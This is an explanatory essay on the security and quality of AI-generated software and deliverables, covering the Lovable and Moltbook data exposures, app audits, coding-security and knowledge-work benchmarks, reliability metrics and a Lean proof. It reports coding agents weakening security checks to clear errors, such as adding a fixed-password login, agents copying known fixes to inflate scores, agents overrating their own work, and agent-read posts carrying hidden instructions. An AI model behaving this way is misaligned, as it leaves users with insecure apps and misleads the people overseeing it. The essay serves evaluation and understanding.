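The company Lovable runs a service that builds web apps from written descriptions. In March 2025 Matt Palmer looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and found that anyone could read its table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer (2025) writes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and the site, which later came back with a $2 fee.

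Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 database addresses without adequate row-level rules, across 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and developers' keys for paid services.

The script checked only home pages without logging in, so it probably missed a good deal. But some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many of the 303 addresses exposed private data. He also worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, though an engineer at Palantir found the same fault independently in April and posted about it.

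Palmer had emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later and, he writes, never replied further. In late April it released a security scanner. By his account, the scanner checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everybody read everything would have passed.

On 24 May Palmer tried Linkable again. The database now seemed to apply its rules to people who had logged in, but it still let anonymous visitors read the data and add to it. He added a record that listed him as having paid. He published his findings five days later.

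The official American record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the vulnerability as disputed and gives Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. The Spanish record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still included that objection as of its last update in April 2026, alongside a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable may be right about what its customers agreed to, but many people who use such services can't program and could judge their app only by whether it worked.

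### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, became famous within days in January 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Moltbook's founder announced that he hadn't written a single line of the code.

In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found within minutes that they could read and change the entire database. Moltbook used Supabase, the same hosted database service as the Lovable apps. Supabase gives every visitor's browser a public key, which is harmless as long as row-level rules limit what the key can access. Moltbook had no such rules. Fortune (2026) reported that an intruder didn't need to log in.

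The database contained access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could take over that agent's account. It also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to users' OpenAI accounts. Visitors could also edit any post, which was worse than usual because thousands of AI agents read the posts and may follow instructions hidden in them.

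Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours later. Moltbook acted quickly but needed four rounds of fixes. The first secured three tables and left others exposed. After the second, Wiz could still change posts. The site presumably looked the same throughout, so the team depended on outsiders to tell it whether each fix had worked.

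The database also showed that Moltbook's most impressive number, its 1.5 million agents, came from only about 17,000 owners. Nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

### Two hundred audited apps

Two well-known failures don't show how common the problem is. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, estimated this from a random sample of 200 public web apps. "Vibe coding" means describing what you want and letting an AI write the program, with little or no review. An AI tool, either Claude Code or Lovable, had written at least 90% of each app's code.

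Deng and colleagues found 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them high or critical. Of the apps, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and 64% had a fault in access control, the kind that exposed Moltbook. Palmer's figure of 10% is much lower mainly because his script looked for one kind of fault from outside the apps, while Deng and colleagues read the source code and counted every kind.

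They also used the code's history and comments to work out how each fault got in. One app's sign-in code looked up the email address and logged the person in without checking the password. A comment in the code marked the check as something to add later. Anyone demonstrating the app would have typed the right password and seen a normal login.

Another app encoded its users' access tokens in a way anyone can reverse, with a comment that this was for a demo. Deng and colleagues attributed 14.7% of the vulnerabilities to such "demo-oriented design". A further 8.4% came from repairs that removed a visible error by weakening a security check. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password. The largest group, 63.4%, arose because the agent or the user didn't recognise what security required.

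### One program, two scores

Two benchmarks measure the gap between working and secure code by testing each program once for function and once for security. The first score is the share of programs that work. The second is the share that work and are also secure, because a program that does nothing would count as secure if security were scored alone.

*BaxBench* (2025) asks a model to write the server side of 28 small applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, 392 tasks in all. It runs functional tests on the result and then attacks it with exploits that security experts wrote. For a calculator application, one functional test sends 3 + 4 − 2 and checks that the answer is 5, while an exploit sends program code instead of a sum. The easiest way to write a calculator is to have the programming language evaluate the user's text directly, which gives correct answers but also runs any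 code the user sends.

OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs most often, 62% of the time. On average across the models, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. The best score for programs that both worked and were secure was 35%, from o3-mini.

For the second benchmark, SusVibes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took tasks from the history of real Python projects:

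1. They found a change in which a project had fixed a security fault and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and deleted the whole feature that had contained the fault.
3. An AI agent wrote a request for the feature that described what it should do and left out the danger.
4. A coding agent then built the feature. The researchers ran the project's functional tests on it, followed by the security tests from the fix.

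A task was kept only if the original, faulty human-written version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

In one of the 186 tasks, an agent had to write the password check for Django, a widely used web framework. Its version gave the right answer every time. But when an account had no usable password, the check replied at once instead of doing the usual slow calculation. An attacker could use this difference in timing, which nobody watching a login screen would notice, to work out which usernames exist.

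The agent with the best functional score, SWE-agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%.

Newer models do much better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes, and the first two rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with tests from February and April 2026. The other rows come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, September 2026).

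| Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Treating the functional score as the share of patches that were safe to release would overstate that share by a factor of seven in the first row and 2.3 in the last. This is a large improvement within a year, and security improved faster than function, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working patches still contained the old fault.

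One of Fable 5.1's successes involved Home Assistant, a program for controlling lights and heating. The original developers had made its error log available at an address that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. An owner who had logged in would have seen the same log with or without the check. Fable 5.1 read the code that handles such addresses, noticed that they bypass the check, and wrote a protected version. No other agent on the leaderboard had managed this.

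As with SWE-bench Verified, models may have memorized the real fixes. Compagna and Wang (2026) report that early agents also found the fixes in the projects' histories, which inflated some scores up to 42-fold. Endor Labs now counts a copied or remembered fix as a failure, which changes the ranking. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) shows that if remembered fixes counted as successes, Opus 5 would lead on security with 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 41.3%.

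The scores don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general. Every SusVibes task is one where a human programmer introduced a security flaw, so ordinary features are probably safer. But the tests check mainly for that flaw, which the project later fixed, so a patch that passes may have others.

### Asking for secure code

The agents scored low even when told to write secure code. Zhao and colleagues included a general security reminder in the runs described above, and Endor Labs tells its agents to follow good security practice.

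More specific advice helped a little: some insecure patches became secure, but some good ones stopped working. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of fault to avoid, the share of patches that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, 14.5% of patches worked and were secure, and 50.0% worked.

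Advice seems to help more on BaxBench's smaller programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) put its 28 applications through three runs, one with a direct request to a model and two with a coding agent. These are the totals:

| Instructions | Worked (of 84) | Worked and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 73 | 51 | 70% |
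| Reminder written to match the exploits | 67 | 58 | 87% |
| Requirements from a security knowledge base | 58 | 49 | 84% |

The reminder in the second row produced seven more good programs, but real users don't know which attacks to expect. The knowledge base is more realistic. It raised the secure share almost as much, but so many more programs failed to work that it produced two fewer good ones than no advice. The last column alone doesn't show this drop.

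Agents do follow most of the security requirements they are given. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build apps to a specification that included security requirements, then tested, for example, whether an ordinary user could open the administrator's list of users. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that Claude Code met 84.7% of the stated requirements and Codex 83.3%. Scores depended far more on the framework than on the agent, with 92–96% on one framework and 73–75% on the other. The hairdresser, though, would have to know about such a requirement to write it down.

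### People write insecure code too

Every fault in SusVibes started as a human mistake. Neither benchmark shows whether agents are any worse than people, because neither has programmers do the same tasks under the same conditions.

In SusVibes, the original developers' code scored 100% on the functional tests and 0% on the security tests, so even the weakest agent beat the developers on security. This doesn't show that agents write more secure code than people, because Zhao and colleagues picked only features that people had implemented insecurely.

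The audit of 200 apps has no human comparison group either. Deng and colleagues cite the rates that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, reports for applications in general. OWASP's rate for access-control faults is 3.74%, compared with 64% in the audit. They warn against comparing the two directly because the methods and the kinds of application differ so much. Four AI audits of the source code, with people checking the results, would probably find many more faults in human-written apps too.

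A fair test would give programmers the same requests without hinting at any security risk, let half of them use an agent, and run the same exploits on everything they wrote. Even that comparison wouldn't quite fit the hairdresser, who wouldn't have written an app without an agent. They would probably have paid for an established booking service or kept using a paper diary, which could expose only one salon's customers.

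### AI reviewers

AI is also fairly good at finding these faults. Deng and colleagues used AI auditors to find the vulnerabilities in their 200 apps, which took about 39 minutes of computing time per app. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps by hand and found nothing that the AI auditors had missed.

The auditors also raised many false alarms. After merging duplicates, Deng and colleagues had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. A second AI agent tested whether each one was exploitable and passed on 1,287. Human reviewers rejected 8% of those, leaving 1,186.

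Single models without such an elaborate set-up miss more. In Appen's *Security Benchmark*, the best of 21 models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4% of 141 human-confirmed vulnerabilities. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests newer models on finding and patching security bugs, and the best score in early November was 80.36%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference between these scores doesn't measure progress.

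An AI review before release would therefore catch many of these faults, including most missing row-level rules, but someone has to run it and act on the results. The 200 apps were already public when Deng and colleagues audited them.

Professional teams have a different problem, which is finding the secure patches among those that merely work. Haynes, who works for a company that sells security tools for coding agents, calculates that Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672, and that 67 of them were secure. Assuming an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each working patch, reviewing all 156 would cost $7,800. An AI reviewer could make this cheaper, but at the detection rates above it would still miss some insecure patches.

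## Finished work judged as a paying client would judge it

Most people who buy professional work open the files they receive and decide whether the work is worth paying for. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 imitate that decision for many kinds of jobs, most of them outside software. In the first results, AI appeared to have nearly caught up with professionals on one benchmark and to be hardly able to do their work on the other.

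### Two ways to judge a delivery

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Each task includes a request and the professional's own deliverable, and about two thirds also include files to work from.

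Other experts from the same occupation ranked the AI's and the professional's work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. The AI's score is the share of comparisons in which an expert rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess anyway, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

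*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws mostly on jobs that freelancers had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After much filtering and some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable.

An evaluator opens all of this in a web viewer, next to the AI's version. The AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. Three evaluators judge, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes.

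| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a professional needed | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical deliverables | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Graders know which work is the AI's | No | Yes |
| Average time per judgment | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

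On GDPval, two equally good professionals would each win half the comparisons if there were no ties, so 47.6% is close to parity. The 2.5% on the index is six projects out of 240, completed by Manus, an AI agent sold as a product. Those six were cheaper than average and made up 1.2% of the projects' total value.

### Where the 45 points come from

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5 took both tests and scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the index.

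Task length explains little of the gap between the GDPval and index results. Experts preferred the AI's work less often on GDPval's longer tasks, and the index's projects are longer. But half of the index's projects with a known duration took a professional 11.5 hours or less. Even if all six of Manus's successes were in that shorter half, its success rate there would be only about 6%.

The standard could even make the gap look too small, because usable work still loses on GDPval if the professional's is better. Other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They called the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings and preferred it to the professional's in 23%. Most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so only around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). If GDPval had measured only whether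 a client could use the work, GPT-5 might have scored about 80%.

The index's evaluators knew which work was the AI's, which may have made them harsher. Two of the paper's co-authors rechecked 50 random projects and found no AI deliverable that the evaluators had wrongly failed. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong failures could still be as high as 5.8%, which would raise the best score to about 8%.

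The paper also reports that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so the high agreement rate is, on its own, weak evidence that the evaluations were reliable.

The choice of projects lowered the index's scores, but probably not by much. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs. If AI could do 90% of the excluded jobs, they would have to make up just over half of an enlarged index to raise the best score to GDPval's 47.6%.

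That leaves the kind of work as the most likely explanation. An agent can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing text and code. To make a good video or 3D model, it also has to look at the result, notice what is wrong and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't do this. Most of the successes were jobs that a specialised generator or plain code could handle, such as sound effects for a retro video game, Halloween advertisements and an interactive chart. The paper doesn't give success rates for each kind of file, so we can't say how many of the 45 points this accounts for.

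### Eight seconds instead of eight minutes

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. One deliverable could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files that contradict each other | 14.8% |

Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In one set of images, a house looked different from each angle. At most 53% of deliverables were incomplete or corrupt, so the agent finished and properly saved at least 47%, but nearly all of those failed as well.

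Polish hid few of these faults. Evaluators needed only 11 minutes because the errors were often glaring, and some web games worked but failed for looking amateurish. Most of the work didn't look finished, so the 2.5% is a poor measure of how much a finished look misleads people.

### Tidy slides and correct sums

Polish mattered more on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. The expert graders spent over an hour on each comparison and still preferred Claude overall.

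GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a long list of checks, including turning every page into an image and looking at it. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better formatting may not account for all of that gain, since the checks also included comparing the work with the request.

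Experts have good reason to prefer tidy slides, because a client may have to show them to a board the same afternoon. But a wrong total in a tidy table can do far more damage than a black square, and a buyer can't tell from a single win rate which of the two errors a model is more likely to make.

Newer results show a similar split. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two scores for AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work. One is scored against a list of criteria, and the other is an Elo rating, the kind that comes from head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are almost level on the criteria, at 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three comparisons in four. Its advantage must come from something the criteria hardly capture. Presentation is an obvious candidate, though better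 judgment about what to include would have the same effect.

### A bathroom, from brief to verdict

One client in the index wanted a new bathroom design and a furniture plan for an apartment. The client supplied a scan of the official floor plan, a close-up of the bathroom, photographs and some extra measurements. The brief asked for:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a board showing the materials, and the 3D model behind the images
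- six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, although the official plan was metric
- detailed plans for one chosen layout, covering the lighting, the electrical outlets, the floor finishes and the installation of the toilet
- a clean copy of the official plan that an architect's drawing program can open.

This comes to more than 25 files, and they all have to be consistent. If the agent misreads the length of one wall on the scan, all six furniture layouts may be wrong.

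The evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's files and then opens the AI's. Under the instructions, the evaluator must stop and fail the project as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, shows what three newer models delivered for what is evidently the same project. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator. It should have been rendered from the 3D model, which was a malformed shape with no surface materials. A client who saw only the picture might have been delighted, but a builder couldn't have taken measurements from it, and the 3D model couldn't have been used to show the opposite wall.

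Claude Fable 5 did best of the three, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but the group judged that a client wouldn't have accepted its work as finished.

The fake picture also helps explain why the index still needs human evaluators, since an AI judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't open the 3D model and discover that the picture is fake. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human one. The judge then passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects (17.9%), while people passed 15 (6.25%), so it accepted at least 28 that people had rejected. It also overrated Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them.

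### From six projects to ninety-nine

Scores on the index have risen quickly. The first five results below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and Scale Labs runs the human grading. The other four are from Anthropic.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
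| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. In 2025 the agents could spend at most $30 per project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. But GPT-5.5 had nearly all of these advantages and still scored only 6.3%, so most of the later gains probably come from better models.

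The first results had encouraged a much gloomier view. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". The claim was limited to "today's AI agents", and the figure was about right for them, apart from the missing writing jobs. Anyone who took it as a lasting limit was badly wrong within 13 months. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly 59% of the projects, so a gap remains between a good demonstration and an acceptable delivery, but its size in any one year is a poor guide to its size in the next.

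A pass-or-fail score can also exaggerate the speed of progress. If many projects fall just short of what a client would accept, a small improvement makes them all acceptable at once. For the same reason, the 2.5% understated how useful the agents already were in 2025. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found mostly broad, continuous progress, with little sign of sudden jumps. GDPval's early results fit that pattern, with OpenAI's best models improving roughly in a straight line from GPT-4o's 12.5% to GPT-5's 39.0%. Those models are now long out of date, so the 47.6% is of little use for judging the agents of December 2026.

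A score of 100% is also the wrong target for the index. The professional's deliverable passes by definition, because evaluators use it as the reference. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would pass on the same projects, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. On the paper's rating scale, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would pass at least half the projects. By that measure, Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is below the professionals but much closer to them than it appears when compared with 100%.

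### What still fails

Anthropic gives no breakdown of Fable 5.2's failures, so the best evidence comes from Fable 5, whose faults were already subtler than those seen in 2025. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models', but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. Its animated advertisement was also smoother than earlier models', but a client would not have accepted either piece as finished. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI in mid-2026 still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, though a skilled person can do both quickly.

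Such faults take longer to notice than a video that is only eight seconds long. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer, and evaluators to agree less often, as the work improved. In 2025 they could recheck every success by hand because there were so few. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 successes, and a hurried evaluator could easily miss a wrong mounting height on one lighting plan. Unnoticed faults may therefore account for some of the rise, but probably not much, because a human professional's work can contain the same kind of hidden mistake.

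Neither benchmark tests the parts of a job that involve working with other people. Agents get a complete brief and never have to ask what the client meant. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. On the other hand, as in METR's review, the agents could not revise their work after a complaint.

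### The time it takes to check

A client who can't tell good deliverables from bad ones has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this does to the time saved. In their scenario, an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + chance of failure × expert's time

An expert needed 404 minutes per task on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, at about 4.5 minutes, and its work fell short 61% of the time:

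4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

So the 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold (404 ÷ 360). Even if every deliverable were good, it would only be about 3.6-fold, because the review alone takes nearly two hours. Using GPT-4o would have taken the expert longer than working without AI.

The estimate understates how useful the AI is in one respect, since an expert would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and would review faster with practice. But it also assumes that the expert catches every bad deliverable, and it leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake, both of which make the AI look more useful than it is. For example, a client who saved time by checking only GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom would not have learned about the missing room until the builder noticed it.

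## When one success is enough and when it is not

The same AI model can look excellent or useless depending on how many tries it gets and how many of them have to succeed. Two short formulas give the size of the difference. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, and suppose the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. Then:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

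chance that all k tries succeed = p^k

Suppose an agent builds a sound booking app 15% of the time, and its maker runs it 20 times. The chance that all 20 apps are faulty is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so the maker has about a 96% chance of getting at least one sound app. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly produce one too. Someone who sees only the best app therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two agents built it.

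The second formula matters for long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

### When the tries aren't independent

These figures can be far off, partly because some tasks are harder than others. For example, two agents might each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks on one try. Agent A solves the same 60% every time and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance on every task.

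| | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 97% | 13% |

Using the 60% average in the formulas gives the right answer only for agent B. Extra tries don't help agent A, but its user can learn which tasks to give it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that you can't distinguish two such agents by their average score.

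The same problem affects the maker with 20 booking apps. If the request never mentions two customers booking at once, all 20 apps may allow double bookings, and the chance that at least one is sound could be far below 96%.

For long jobs the 36% may be too low, because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. If it notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, a step succeeds about 98.8% of the time and the whole job about 79%. But later steps may be harder than earlier ones, as when an agent extends a growing program, which would lower the figure.

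### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who test AI-written code often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed. The benchmark tests agents on simulated customers who want refunds or changed bookings. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs pass^k, because each customer gets only one answer.

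pass@k suits programming because automatic tests can pick out the try that worked. A developer with good tests can run an agent 20 times and keep the version that passes. Without such tests, the user may well keep the best-looking one.

To estimate either measure, researchers run the agent n times on a task and count the successes, c. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

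pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Say an agent succeeds in three of five tries. There are ten ways to pick two of the five. Three of these pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. *τ-bench* calculates the score for each task and then averages the scores, so it doesn't assume that all tasks are equally hard.

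*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^3 by the success rate on a single try. Agent A would score 1 on this measure and agent B 0.36, although both solve 60% of the tasks.

### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistent models are on questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and under the strict score a model must be right across repeated tries and variants.

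The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one right answer in every family, so they had the necessary ability but used it inconsistently. The gap was much larger among weaker models. One got at least one right answer in nearly every family but met the strict standard in only 18.6% of them.

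For the best models, much of the drop comes from requiring several right answers instead of one. Four independent answers, each 97% likely to be right, would all be right only 89% of the time. A fall from 97% to 86% therefore doesn't require any special weakness with repeats or variants, but it does show that a model with a 97% score can be far from dependable.

Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models were prone to get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the mistake would look absurd to a person. Models would probably be more consistent on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the overall score is a poor guide to a job that involves only text.

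Rewording a question can help a model as well as hurt it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. Both percentages would grow with more rewordings, because each one gives the model another chance to fail or succeed.

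### Agents, run five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that ran on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks: the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, and GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve browsing the web and working with files. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

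Their overall reliability score combines measures of whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, and reports confidence that matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

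That sounds as if agents have hardly become more dependable, but the score doesn't measure dependability in the everyday sense. For a task that an agent solves with frequency p, the consistency of its results is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds gets a consistency score of 1, and so does an agent that always fails. Suppose older models never solved a certain task and a new one solves it 80% of the time. Consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36, while the chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from zero to 33%. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from skill, which helps engineers see what to work on. But an agent's score can stay flat while the number of jobs people can safely give it grows.

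Faulty tests can distort such results too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose substantially without the faulty tasks, though consistency didn't reliably improve.

How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks everything, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The damage each failure does also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and that an average failure rate doesn't show this difference. It therefore adds two questions about systems that act in the world: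 whether they can recover from a failure, and whether people can keep them under control.

### A proof has to succeed only once

A correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

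In an ordinary mathematical paper, fluent writing can keep a reader from noticing a gap in the argument. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, however good the prose around it. A proof also covers every case, whereas tests check a program only on the inputs someone chose.

A few things can still go wrong, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled them out within a day:

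1. The formal statement might not be the real Riemann hypothesis. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a version that experts had vetted.
2. The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code might prove something similar but easier. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. The checking software might have a fault. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted the proof.

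The third check matters most to anyone worried about appearances, because an easy theorem could be given a famous theorem's name and still have a valid proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, the proof's author could have added the conclusion as an assumption.

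One success was enough here because the question was whether the hypothesis is true. The proof doesn't show how often Claude could do such a thing, or how it would have done without Alpöge. METR's maintainers would hardly have welcomed 17 million lines of code, but tidiness matters little here because nobody will need to adapt the proof for another user.

Programmers can also prove that software meets a specification, if someone first writes down precisely what the program should do. For most apps nobody does, and a proof that a booking app meets its specification would not help if the specification left out the case where two customers want the same slot.

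### Games rebuilt from the finished program

People who want to modify an old video game or run it on a new machine need its source code, which they usually can't get. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the finished program to source code that could have produced it. The strictest form is a matching decompilation, whose source code must produce a byte-for-byte copy of the original program when compiled with the original compiler and settings.

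TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why decompilation suits coding agents well. They get a clear pass or fail after each try and can continue for hours without a person to grade their work. An agent that gets a function right only 15% of the time can still be useful, because the pass-or-fail check identifies the successful try.

Volunteers used to need years to reverse engineer a moderately sized video game. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a website where they shared this work, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that AI could now speed up the work significantly with the right guidance and review, but had broken the community side of it.

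A project without an automatic comparison went much worse. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. This steady progress led Heumann to believe the quality was high.

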